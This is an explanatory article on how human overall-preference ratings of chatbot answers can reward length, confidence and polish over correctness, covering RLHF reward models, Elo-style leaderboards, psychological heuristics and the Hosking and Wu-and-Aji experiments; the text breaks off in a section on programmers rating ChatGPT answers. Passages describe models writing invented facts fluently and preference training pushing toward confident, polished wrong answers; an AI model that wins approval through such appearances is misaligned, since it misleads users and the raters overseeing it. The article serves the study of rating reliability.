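# Overall-preference ratings and the substitution of surface cues for correctness

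## What are raters asked when they are asked for an overall judgment?

An overall-preference rating is one person's judgment of an AI system's answer, given as a single score or a single choice. The systems are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Developers rely on these ratings because most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a cover letter or a week's meal plan, has no answer key that a computer could use to mark it. Instead, developers show the answers to people and ask which one is better.

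A rater asked for an overall judgment has to combine many qualities into one verdict. One is correctness, meaning whether the factual claims in an answer are true. To judge it, the rater usually has to know the subject already or look it up. Other qualities are surface cues, such as length, headings and bullet points, a confident tone, and the presence of citations, which a rater can notice without checking any facts. A good deal of research since 2023 has been motivated by the worry that raters substitute surface cues for correctness when one verdict has to cover both. How much a rating task allows this depends partly on the instructions its raters receive.

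### One rating, start to finish

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) gave a typical task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Wu and Aji admitted only workers in the United States with more than 5,000 completed assignments and a success rate of at least 99%. Each worker saw a question, such as how best to deal with stress, and two answers side by side, without the names of the models. One answer might recommend exercise, sleep and the support of friends, while the other might recommend ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji had planted the errors, and some were much harder to notice, such as an invented meditation teacher. The worker picked the better answer or declared a tie, and could not submit until 20 seconds had passed. Wu and Aji also hired 20 expert raters, who spent about two minutes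 on each comparison.

The other common format is a score. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed paid online workers from the platform Prolific a prompt and two responses, and asked them to rate each response from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The tasks were writing news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The raters received 30 pence per pair, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. At that rate, the median worker spent less than a minute and a half reading everything and rating both responses. A separate group received 60 pence per pair to go through a list of possible errors, and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

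Pairwise choice requires less of raters than scoring does. A rater who gives a 4 needs some idea of what a 4 means, and different raters may have different ideas. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) chose pairwise comparison because a consistent grading rubric was difficult to set for so many users, and users don't need one to pick the better of two answers. The pairwise format still doesn't specify what "better" means.

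### Where accuracy stands in the instructions

Hosking and colleagues let raters decide what an overall score should measure. Their instructions told raters to use "whatever criteria you think are important", to imagine being the user who had sent the prompt, and to consider how happy they would be with each response. The instructions deliberately left out accuracy, because the researchers wanted to find out which errors raters would penalize unprompted. Raters did penalize factual errors, but only slightly.

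The question behind the largest public collection of ratings is nearly as open. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website since renamed LMArena and then Arena, where unpaid visitors enter any prompt they like and two anonymous models answer. Visitors vote for one of the models, a tie, or "both are bad", and see the models' names after the vote. The launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, described the task as a vote for "which one is better". Arena's *How It Works* now tells visitors to decide "which answer best fits your needs". Neither wording mentions accuracy. Companies have copied the format for internal use. NVIDIA has an arena for answers about driving videos, with five degrees of preference plus buttons for "both bad" and for skipping, and describes the choice as based solely on "output quality".

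There is a decent case for the Arena wording. "Your needs" hardly excludes accuracy, since someone who needs the boiling point of ethanol needs the correct one. Visitors also write their own prompts and know what they are for, while hired raters often have to guess. But people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, and the wording does not require them to check the one they get.

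OpenAI gave its raters more prescriptive instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. For each output, the contractor gave an overall score from 1 to 7 and ticked yes-or-no boxes, then ranked all the outputs for that prompt from best to worst. Under the instructions for the final evaluations, outputs should be helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. But the contractor should favor the more helpful output if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject is not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law.

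OpenAI's instructions for evaluating the finished model ranked truthfulness above helpfulness. For the ratings that trained the model, however, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors put helpfulness above both truthfulness and harmlessness. They acknowledged the mismatch and wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. Their main difficulty was with harmful requests, where putting harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model when to refuse. They left that for later work, but ranked truthfulness below helpfulness as well. Anyone who reads only the published excerpt from the evaluation instructions will therefore get the wrong idea of what the training data rewarded.

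Anthropic's instructions from the same year warned raters most strongly about false claims. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowd raters to converse with a model and choose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses at each turn. The longer guidance still relied on the rater's "overall judgment", but it warned that the model often made up facts, websites and statistics, asked raters to fact-check specific claims, and told them to be very careful not to reward anything false. One of its worked examples rated a reply quoting $317 for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta as "terrible" because the model had no access to prices or even to the date.

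Bai and colleagues, however, did not expect their raters to do much fact-checking, and the raters did not do much. They often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, which the researchers called probably one of the simplest lies to debunk, since one click would expose them. The researchers mentioned this in passing and gave no count, so it does not show how often the raters failed to check, but it does show that a plain written warning was not enough to make them check reliably.

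### What the ratings are for

Developers train models on these ratings, and leaderboards rank models by them.

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, it has three steps. Contractors first write good answers to sample prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them. Next, contractors rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs with a winner and a loser. A second model, the reward model, learns from these pairs to predict which answer a person would prefer. It does this by giving each answer a single number, r, and training consists of making the following quantity as small as possible on average:

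loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss is small when the winning answer's score is well above the losing answer's, and large when the order is wrong. In the last step, the language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise those scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model replaces the human raters in this step, and it was trained only on which answers they ranked above which others.

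Much of the information raters provide is lost. OpenAI's contractors could mark a response as containing made-up content, but the loss above does not use that label. Bai and colleagues let raters say how strongly they preferred a response, then discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. In the resulting data, rejecting a response for inventing a statistic looks the same as rejecting one for being curt.

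Ranking starts from the same kind of pairs. The best-known method is the Elo system from chess, which LMSYS adopted when it launched the Arena. Each competitor has a rating, and the expected result for A against B is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A is rated 1300 and model B 1200, the exponent is −0.25 and E is 0.64, so A is expected to win about 64 of every 100 votes, with a tie counting as half. With a 400-point lead, A would be expected to win about 10 votes in 11. After each vote, the ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. With the step size of 32 that Wu and Aji used, A would gain about 11.5 points for beating B and lose about 20.5 for losing to it.

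Like Elo, the Bradley-Terry model, which Arena now uses, gives each competitor a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the probability that one beats the other. It estimates all the strengths together from the full record of votes, whereas Elo updates them after each vote. Chiang and colleagues switched because the Bradley-Terry estimates have better statistical properties. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are still anonymous count toward the ranking, and the calculation can include other features, which is how the site adjusts for style.

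The reward model's loss has the same form, with individual answers in place of competitors. Bai and colleagues put one unit of their reward model's score at about 174 Elo points. Arena also shares some of its votes with model developers, and when it was called LMArena, it told visitors that their preferences had already changed how models are trained. In both ranking and training, the calculation begins after the rater has decided what counts as better. A rating of 1300 means that people often chose a model's answers, but the formula does not account for whether those answers were true.

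### Noise averages out, shared bias does not

People who run large rating projects tend to accept that single ratings are unreliable and rely on collecting many of them. Bai and colleagues wrote of the "wisdom of the crowd". Combining many ratings reduces random errors but doesn't remove errors that raters share.

Suppose raters compare two models, one plain and usually right, the other polished and often wrong, and raters who check facts prefer the plain model 70% of the time. If a fifth of the raters vote at random instead, the plain model's share falls to 66%, and its lead shrinks from about 147 Elo points to about 115. It still wins, and more votes make that result clearer. Individual carelessness of this sort is noise because it favors neither model.

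Suppose instead that every rater gets the same instruction, to say how happy they would be with the answer, and that most therefore judge clarity and tone without checking anything. The first model's share of the votes might fall to 40%. The standard error of that figure is about 5 percentage points with 100 votes and about half a point with 10,000, but the extra votes don't remove shared rater bias, an error that many raters make in the same direction. If each rater's score is q + b + e, where q is the quality one wants to measure, b is the shared error and e is the rater's individual error, then averaging over n raters shrinks the e part roughly as 1/√n and leaves b unchanged.

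Real carelessness is somewhat more harmful than the example suggests. Zhao, Rush and Goyal argue in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that bad votes can corrupt an open leaderboard even when they make up only 10% of the total. Some of these votes come from apathetic voters, but others come from adversarial voters who push the results in a particular direction, so their votes are bias rather than noise.

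Every rater reads the instruction, so it is an obvious source of shared bias. Hosking and colleagues saw its influence in their own data. They collected overall scores from raters who had been checking for errors and from raters who had not, and the first group's scores tracked nearly every type of error more closely. LMArena takes roughly the view that an open instruction avoids this problem, because raters will choose different criteria and their quirks will cancel out ("Everyone votes differently, and that's okay!"). That argument holds for matters of taste, where some people like jokes and others dislike them, but it is much weaker for fact-checking. Checking takes time, so raters left to themselves have a common reason to skimp on it, and few will check so much that they make up for the rest.

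Agreement between raters, the usual measure of quality in this work, does not distinguish noise from bias. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their training contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their crowd raters and Anthropic's own researchers. Low figures like these suggest noise or real differences of opinion, but a high figure would not rule out bias, because two raters who believe the same invented statistic will agree.

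Raters' standards can also shift together. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. Voters could not see which models they were judging, yet for the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose within individual voters, so a change in who was voting does not explain it. Averaging over more than a million votes did not remove this drift. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, so the drift did not affect the choice between the two answers. A stricter standard applies equally to both answers and cancels out when a voter compares them. A taste for length or confidence would still affect the comparison, because one answer is usually longer or more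 confident than the other.

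## Why would a rater judge how an answer looks instead of whether it is right?

A bias that many raters share probably has a common cause, and psychologists had proposed several possible causes long before people began rating chatbots. Their experiments used arithmetic puzzles, a college instructor, colored text and stock tips. Because none involved AI answers, the experiments give reasons to expect raters to rely on appearances but do not measure how much raters do so.

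### Answering an easier question

The broadest explanation is attribute substitution. In *Representativeness Revisited*, Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed that people often respond to a difficult question by answering an easier one. A rater who has difficulty telling whether an answer is right may instead judge whether it looks like the work of someone who knows the subject.

How easy a question is depends on what psychologists call accessibility, or how readily a thought comes to mind. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) gave the example of a tower of toy blocks. People see its height at once, but they have to multiply to find the area the blocks would cover on the floor. Kahneman also listed properties that people register without trying, such as size, similarity, whether something is pleasant, and how easily the mind takes it in. The list does not include truth, though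 Kahneman did not present it as complete.

Quick answers would do little harm if people routinely checked them. Frederick tested whether they do with a puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Although one addition would have exposed the mistake, 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students answered wrong. The puzzle is better evidence that people often don't check their answers than that they substitute an easier question, since it isn't obvious what easier question "10 cents" answers.

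Expertise does not reliably prevent raters from judging an answer by how it looks, because an expert's knowledge helps only when the expert stops to use it. Kahneman and Frederick described a 1969 survey of 84 people at psychology meetings, several of whom had written statistics texts. The respondents put too much trust in small samples, although most could have worked out the correct answers with a quick calculation.

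### One impression colors another

The halo effect is the influence of a general impression on judgments of particular qualities. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 Michigan students one of two interviews with the same instructor, a Belgian with a fairly strong accent. He was warm and respectful toward his students in one interview, and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. His accent appealed to about half of the first group and very few of the second.

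To check whether the instructor had simply smiled more in the warm interview, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to another 34 students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. The silent tapes could not rule out a change in his accent. Of the students who had watched with sound, most of those asked denied that liking or disliking him had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. If raters of AI answers are equally unaware of this influence, asking them to explain their choices will not reveal a halo effect.

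Nisbett and Wilson wanted to show that a halo effect can distort judgments of things people can see. A weaker effect may be enough to sway a rater who cannot tell whether a date is right. The rater has to guess, and a good impression of the rest of the answer makes them more likely to guess that the date is correct. Nisbett and Wilson also described an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall that is closer to rating text. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor.

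A later study, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, gives weaker evidence of distorted judgment than the 1977 result. People who heard beforehand that a lecturer was warm rated him a more effective teacher than people who heard that he was cold. But warmth may help someone teach, whereas it does not improve an accent.

### What is easy to read seems true

Another explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to see against a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the harder-to-see statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier-to-see ones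 significantly more often.

The result is striking because color has no bearing on geography, but the effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with about 0.49 for the better-known effect of repeating a statement. *Processing of veracity cues* describes the research on visual fluency as sparse compared with the work on repetition. Wording can have a similar effect. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, cited an experiment in which people were more inclined to believe that birds of a feather "flock together" than that they "flock conjointly".

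Applying these findings to chatbots takes some extrapolation. Two answers on a rating screen normally share a font and a color, so any difference in fluency must come from clearer sentences or better organization. Reber and Unkelbach also noted that fluency matters most when it is unexpected, after a run of harder material. If both answers read smoothly, fluency should give neither much of an advantage.

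### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Research on confidence comes closer to what raters do, because the participants were judging advice. In three experiments, Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate and fairly realistic estimates, while the other was overconfident, giving, for example, 95% instead of 70%. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) adds that both advisers were right about the same number of the 24 stocks. Two-thirds of the students would still rather have hired the overconfident one. In the third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct predictions students thought an adviser had made. Price and Stone called this a confidence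 heuristic, meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

People stop relying on this heuristic when they can see who is right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had participants guess people's weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either always right or always wrong. When participants learned after each photograph how far off the advice had been, they rated confident advisers who were wrong as less credible (2.39 on average) than hesitant advisers who were wrong (2.98).

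Without that feedback, participants could not tell the accurate advisers from the inaccurate ones. They rated the confident advisers as more credible, and on average moved their guesses 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's figure, compared with 60% for a hesitant one. Arena voters are in a similar position, since the site shows them the models' names after a vote but not which answer was correct.

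Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that the preference for confidence reversed among people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. These people tended to read high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the context suggested that certainty was justified. That exception may cover many of the questions people ask chatbots. Unlike a confident forecast of next year's stock prices, a confident answer about the date of a treaty doesn't seem foolish, even when the date is wrong.

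### Looking is cheap and checking is not

A simpler explanation is that checking takes work. Sah and colleagues tested this too, by letting 126 participants buy feedback on their adviser for one lottery ticket per photograph, when a participant could win at most two. Participants bought it only about 22% of the time. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Confident advisers were therefore less likely to be checked, as well as more persuasive.

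A reader notices the tone of an answer immediately, but looking up one fact can take minutes. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the median rater spent less than 90 seconds on a pair of responses and was paid 30 pence for it. If each response had contained eight factual claims and each claim had taken two minutes to look up, checking both responses would have taken 32 minutes, and the rater would have earned less than 60 pence an hour. When pay is fixed per pair, it makes sense for a rater to go by appearances, regardless of any psychological bias.

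In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra work changes what people report. They gave 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, supposedly from an AI, and the worker had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand and planted the errors. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the correct value.

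Workers who had to supply a correction reported fewer errors. They accepted more wrong figures but also raised fewer false alarms about correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics found no difference. The extra step made people more reluctant to object without making them worse judges overall, which matters to anyone who relies on raters to report errors.

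Performance pay made no meaningful difference. Half of the workers were offered a 75-pence bonus, on top of £1.95, for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence per worker, which may have been too little to change anyone's behavior. Beck and colleagues also suggested that the workers were already trying hard and that parts of the task were too difficult for them. The types of error the workers missed support this. They caught 82% of the figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which emissions to count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

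Attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than the bonus did. Workers who viewed AI more favorably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. About half of the workers had not taken the attitude survey, and they performed much like those who viewed AI more favorably.

All these workers had the evidence in a table next to the figure, but a person rating a chatbot's answer usually has to find it.

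### Two routes to the same bad rating

A wrong answer can get a good rating because the rater never notices the error (a missed error) or notices it but gives it little weight (underweighting). The two problems can produce the same average score, but they need different remedies.

Suppose a rater scores two answers, one plain and correct, the other polished and wrong. Polish adds 0.5 points. The error costs 2 points if the rater notices it, which happens with probability d. On average, the polished answer leads by

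0.5 − 2d

If the rater notices the error one time in five, d is 0.2 and the expected penalty is 0.4. The polished wrong answer then scores 0.1 points higher on average, even though the rater cares four times as much about the error as about the polish. The two answers tie on average when d is 0.25, the value of the polish divided by the full penalty for the error.

A vote between the two answers makes the problem worse because it ignores the size of the lead. The polished answer wins by half a point when the rater misses the error and loses by 1.5 points when the rater notices it, but each outcome counts as one vote. If raters notice the error 20% of the time (d = 0.2), the polished wrong answer gets 80% of the votes, a lead of about 240 Elo points. It keeps its majority until raters notice the error half the time. At d = 0.4, average scores would favor the correct answer by 0.3 points, but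 the wrong answer would still win 60% of the votes.

Now suppose that the rater notices the error every time but takes off only 0.4 points for it. The polished answer again leads by 0.1 on average. Telling raters to take errors more seriously could fix this case, but it would help much less when they miss the error. With d at 0.2, doubling the penalty from 2 points to 4 would put the correct answer ahead on average score, but it would not change any votes, because the raters who chose the wrong answer never saw the error. More time, better sources or more knowledge would raise d, but would not help a rater who already notices every error and takes off little for it.

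Researchers can tell from individual ratings, but not from the average score, whether raters are missing errors or underweighting them. When errors are missed, a few raters take off a lot of points and the rest take off none, whereas when errors are underweighted, nearly everyone takes off a little. Researchers can also ask raters to list the errors they found.

When checking takes a lot of effort, the main result is that raters miss errors. A halo effect could also lead them to excuse errors, since a rater who likes an answer may look less hard for errors or forgive the ones they find. Polish can also affect d directly, as confidence did when Sah and colleagues put a price on feedback. If polish lowers d from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the polished wrong answer wins on average instead of losing. These values of d are only illustrations. The real rate depends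 heavily on the kind of error, as the workers who checked emissions figures showed.

### When polish is a reasonable guide

Raters sometimes have good reason to use surface cues. Clear organization helps the reader, so it deserves some credit. Polish may also be evidence of accuracy, in which case a rater who cannot check the answer should take it into account.

Reber and Unkelbach made this case for fluency. In their account, a statement's fluency comes from repetition, so if most of the statements people have encountered are true, most fluent statements are true. Suppose that 90% of fluent statements are true and that people believe 60% of them, whether true or false. They will be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, which is better than chance. Laboratory experiments make fluency look like a worse guide than it is, because researchers deliberately make it unrelated to truth.

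This is a good defense of believing what one reads, but a weaker defense of a rater who has to choose between two answers. To keep the calculation simple, Reber and Unkelbach assumed that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. Under that assumption, fluency does not help anyone tell them apart, and the argument depends entirely on a high proportion of statements being true. Reber and Unkelbach did suggest reasons why true statements might be more fluent. For instance, a fact has one true version and many possible false ones, so people should come across the true version more often.

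Polish helps a rater choose the correct answer only if correct answers are polished more often than wrong ones. Suppose that 80% of answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones are polished. A polished answer then has an 89% chance of being correct, compared with 70% for a plain one. If wrong answers are polished just as often as correct ones, the chance is 80% either way. If 90% of the wrong answers are polished, polish is misleading, because a polished answer has a 73% chance of being correct, compared with 94% for a plain one.

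When people write the answers, polish may well be a sign that an answer is right, because people who take the time to word an answer carefully often take the time to research it too. Confidence can also be informative. Sah and colleagues noted that advisers' natural confidence often goes with accuracy, although the relationship can be weak and is sometimes absent.

How an answer looks is a less reliable sign of whether it is right when it comes from a language model, which can write an invented fact as smoothly as a real one. It is also less reliable when whoever produces the answers gains by looking good. Isegoria's *People prefer confidence to expertise* (2009) reports an experiment by Don Moore in which four volunteers sold advice to people who were guessing weights from photographs. Buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not the advice itself. Confident advisers sold more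 from the start, and over eight rounds the advisers gave increasingly precise answers. This trend disappeared when buyers only had to decide whether or not to buy. Training a model on people's preferences could create a similar pressure by rewarding polish whether or not the facts are right.

People can learn to stop trusting a cue. In an experiment by Unkelbach that Reber and Unkelbach described, participants first saw statements that they knew to be true or false. For one group, all the easy-to-read statements were false, and that group later judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy ones. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that such a reversal was easier to teach with color contrast than with repetition. But participants can learn this only if they know which of the training statements are false. A rater who picks a polished wrong answer rarely finds out that it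 was wrong, so they have little reason to trust polish less next time.

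## How much do factual errors lower an overall score?

Two 2023 experiments tested how much factual errors lower overall ratings. Hosking and colleagues looked for errors in ordinary answers and compared them with the scores, while Wu and Aji planted errors and looked at how people voted. In both, crowd raters penalized factual errors, but less than they penalized some faults that are easier to see.

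### Errors in ordinary answers

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts from four language models (two sizes of Cohere's Command, plus MPT and Falcon) and from human writers. One group of raters gave the 1-to-5 overall scores, and the other marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error:

- factual errors
- inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes what the article said
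- self-contradiction
- irrelevant material
- wrong format or length
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- bad grammar or spelling
- harmful content
- stepping outside a chatbot's role, for instance by offering to make a phone call

The researchers then used a Lasso regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score. An ordinary linear regression starts from a baseline score, subtracts a weight for each error present, and chooses the weights that bring its predictions closest to the real scores. With ten types of error, some of them rare, it will give nearly all of them some weight, partly by accident. Lasso adds a charge for weight. In its usual form it minimizes

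(1/2n) Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + α Σ |weight|

where n is the number of texts and α sets the size of the charge. Hosking and colleagues used an α of 0.01. A type of error gets a weight only if it improves the predictions enough to cover the charge.

Six of the ten error types had a nonzero weight in the regression. Refusals lowered scores the most. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered them, but by much less. The weights barely changed when the researchers repeated the regression, leaving out one error type each time.

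The four types with no weight were also the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 2% of texts. Lasso shrinks the weights of rare errors more, so the result doesn't mean that raters tolerate harmful content or bad grammar. If each label enters the regression as 0 or 1, and an error appears in a share p of texts independently of the other types, the penalty reduces its weight by about α/(p(1 − p)). Raters marked factual errors in about 6% of texts and refusals in about 2%, which makes the reductions about 0.18 and 0.5 points. Harmful content appeared in about 0.3% of texts and would have had to lower scores by more than three points to get any weight. The penalty doesn't explain why factual errors had so much less weight than refusals, because it reduced the weight of refusals more and they still had the largest weight.

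Different people gave the scores and marked the errors, so the regression cannot show whether the scorers missed errors or noticed them but gave them too little weight. Some of the gap is probably due to refusals being easy to spot. The people marking errors agreed much more about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

The error labels are a more serious problem, because they came from crowd raters too. In a follow-up experiment on tone, Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of ordinary answers themselves and found factual errors in 20.3% of them, whereas crowd raters had marked errors in 4.3%. If the rates in the first experiment were similar, the measured weight applies only to the minority of errors that crowd raters could find when told to look. The raters who gave overall scores weren't told to look for errors and probably missed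 most of the rest. If unmarked errors don't affect the overall score, the average factual error lowers it by only about a fifth of the measured weight.

Some of the marks were probably wrong as well. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these responses lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspected that raters formed a general impression first and let it influence the individual labels, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students did when they rated the instructor's accent. If this happened with ordinary responses, the weight for factual errors would be too high, because one group of raters would mark nonexistent errors in the same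 poor answers that the other group scored low.

The tasks and models also limit how far the result applies. Someone rating a product description may reasonably care more about how well it reads than about one wrong detail. The models were modest even for 2023, and current ones are far more capable. If the errors that remain are mostly hard to spot, a typical error may now lower the overall score less than it did then.

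Even a heavy penalty for factual errors would lower a model's average score only slightly when errors are uncommon. In this experiment, raters marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts and 4.2% of Falcon's. If having errors had lowered a text's score by a full point, the difference in error rates would have shifted the human average by only 0.04 points relative to Falcon's.

### Planted errors

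Wu and Aji avoided the labeling problem because they knew which answers were wrong. They took 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 answer each one in 12 ways, then edited by hand any answers that didn't follow instructions. An answer could be correct, contain one of three levels of factual error, or contain the language mistakes of an advanced or intermediate learner of English. Each version was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

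Wu and Aji compared every kind of answer with every other, in both orders, on all 40 questions, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. They divided these among 377 crowd raters, who judged about 14 each, and gave a sample of 200 to 20 expert raters. Raters counted as experts if they had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were experts in reading English but not necessarily in the subject of the question.

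Wu and Aji turned the overall choices into Elo ratings, treating each kind of answer as a competitor:

| Kind of answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
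| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Crowd raters gave the long answer with several major errors an Elo rating of 1025 and the short correct answer 970. This 55-point lead means the wrong answer has an expected score of about 58% against the correct one. Experts rated the wrong answer lower, at 892 to the correct answer's 1029, which reduces its expected score to about 31%.

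The crowd gave its highest rating to the long correct answer, and at each length it rated answers with several major errors below correct ones. But it gave accuracy too little weight relative to length. Averaged over the six rows of the table, halving an answer's length lowered its rating by about 93 points with the crowd and 154 with the experts. Replacing a correct answer with one containing several major errors lowered the rating by about 50 points with the crowd and 234 with the experts.

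Careless clicking cannot fully explain this, because raters who choose at random should shrink all the penalties by roughly the same proportion. The crowd raters read closely enough to penalize shortness about 60% as heavily as the experts did, but they penalized major errors only about a fifth as heavily.

Crowd raters also made little distinction between small errors and absurd ones. Among the long answers, several minor errors lowered the crowd's score by 59 points and several major errors lowered it by 66, compared with 138 and 270 for the experts. Minor errors were mostly made-up names and wrong numbers, which a rater would have to look up. But a rater shouldn't have to look anything up to doubt the advice about ten cups of coffee, which counted as a major error, so the difficulty of checking is only part of the explanation. Some crowd raters must have skimmed, or noticed the advice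 and given it little weight.

Wu and Aji also wrote that judges favored answers with factual errors over answers with grammatical ones. The human ratings barely support this. Crowd raters put the long answer with major factual errors only 10 points above the long answer with grammar mistakes, and experts put it 216 points below. The ratings from GPT-4 and Claude, the two language models used as judges, fit the claim much better. Among human raters, length was the feature that most clearly outweighed accuracy.

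Preferring the longer answer can be reasonable. A hundred words on coping with stress contain more advice than fifty, and some readers may prefer five good tips and a silly one to two good tips. The preference is harder to defend when most of the tips are bad.

The expert ratings are also imprecise because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons. The standard error of a win rate is therefore about 9 percentage points, or roughly 60 Elo points. The 270-point gap between the long correct answer and the long one with major errors is too large to be due to chance, but the 137-point gap behind the experts' reversal is less certain. The crowd ratings are much more precise, with about 880 comparisons for each kind of answer. Wu and Aji published the work at the COLING conference in January 2025, but the experiment uses GPT-4 as it was in mid-2023.

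### What pooling does to a 58% mistake

Combining votes makes a shared mistake more certain. Suppose that each rater independently picks the wrong answer with probability p. The chance that a majority of n raters picks it, for odd n, is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. With p = 0.58 and five raters, the chances of three, four and five wrong votes are 0.344, 0.238 and 0.066, which add up to about 65%. With 101 raters, the majority is wrong about 95% of the time. A project that replaced single ratings with panels of 101 would be paying a hundred times as much to get this comparison wrong more reliably.

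Pooling ratings helps when most raters are right. At the experts' error rate of 31%, a majority of five raters is wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority of 101 is almost never wrong.

Treating an expected Elo result as a probability is a simplification. Because of ties, an expected result of 58% doesn't mean that 58% of raters chose the wrong answer. The result also depends on all the comparisons involving either kind of answer, not just those between the two.

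The calculation also assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that 80% of raters choose the wrong answer on the half of the questions with subtle errors, and 36% do on the other half. The average is still 58%, but a large panel would be wrong on about half of the questions instead of 95% of them. Pooling the ratings would correct the minority's mistakes on the easier questions but not the majority's mistakes on the harder ones.

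### Raters who know the subject

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied people who had particular knowledge of the topics, unlike the crowd workers and Wu and Aji's experts. The researchers put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked the answers line by line and found errors in 52% of them.

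Twelve programmers, mostly students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones on up to eight of the questions. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, producing 56 pairs of ratings. They could search the web and run the code, and all of them ran code from at least one answer. They also rated each answer's correctness before saying which they preferred, so the setup favored accuracy more than asking only for an overall judgment would have.

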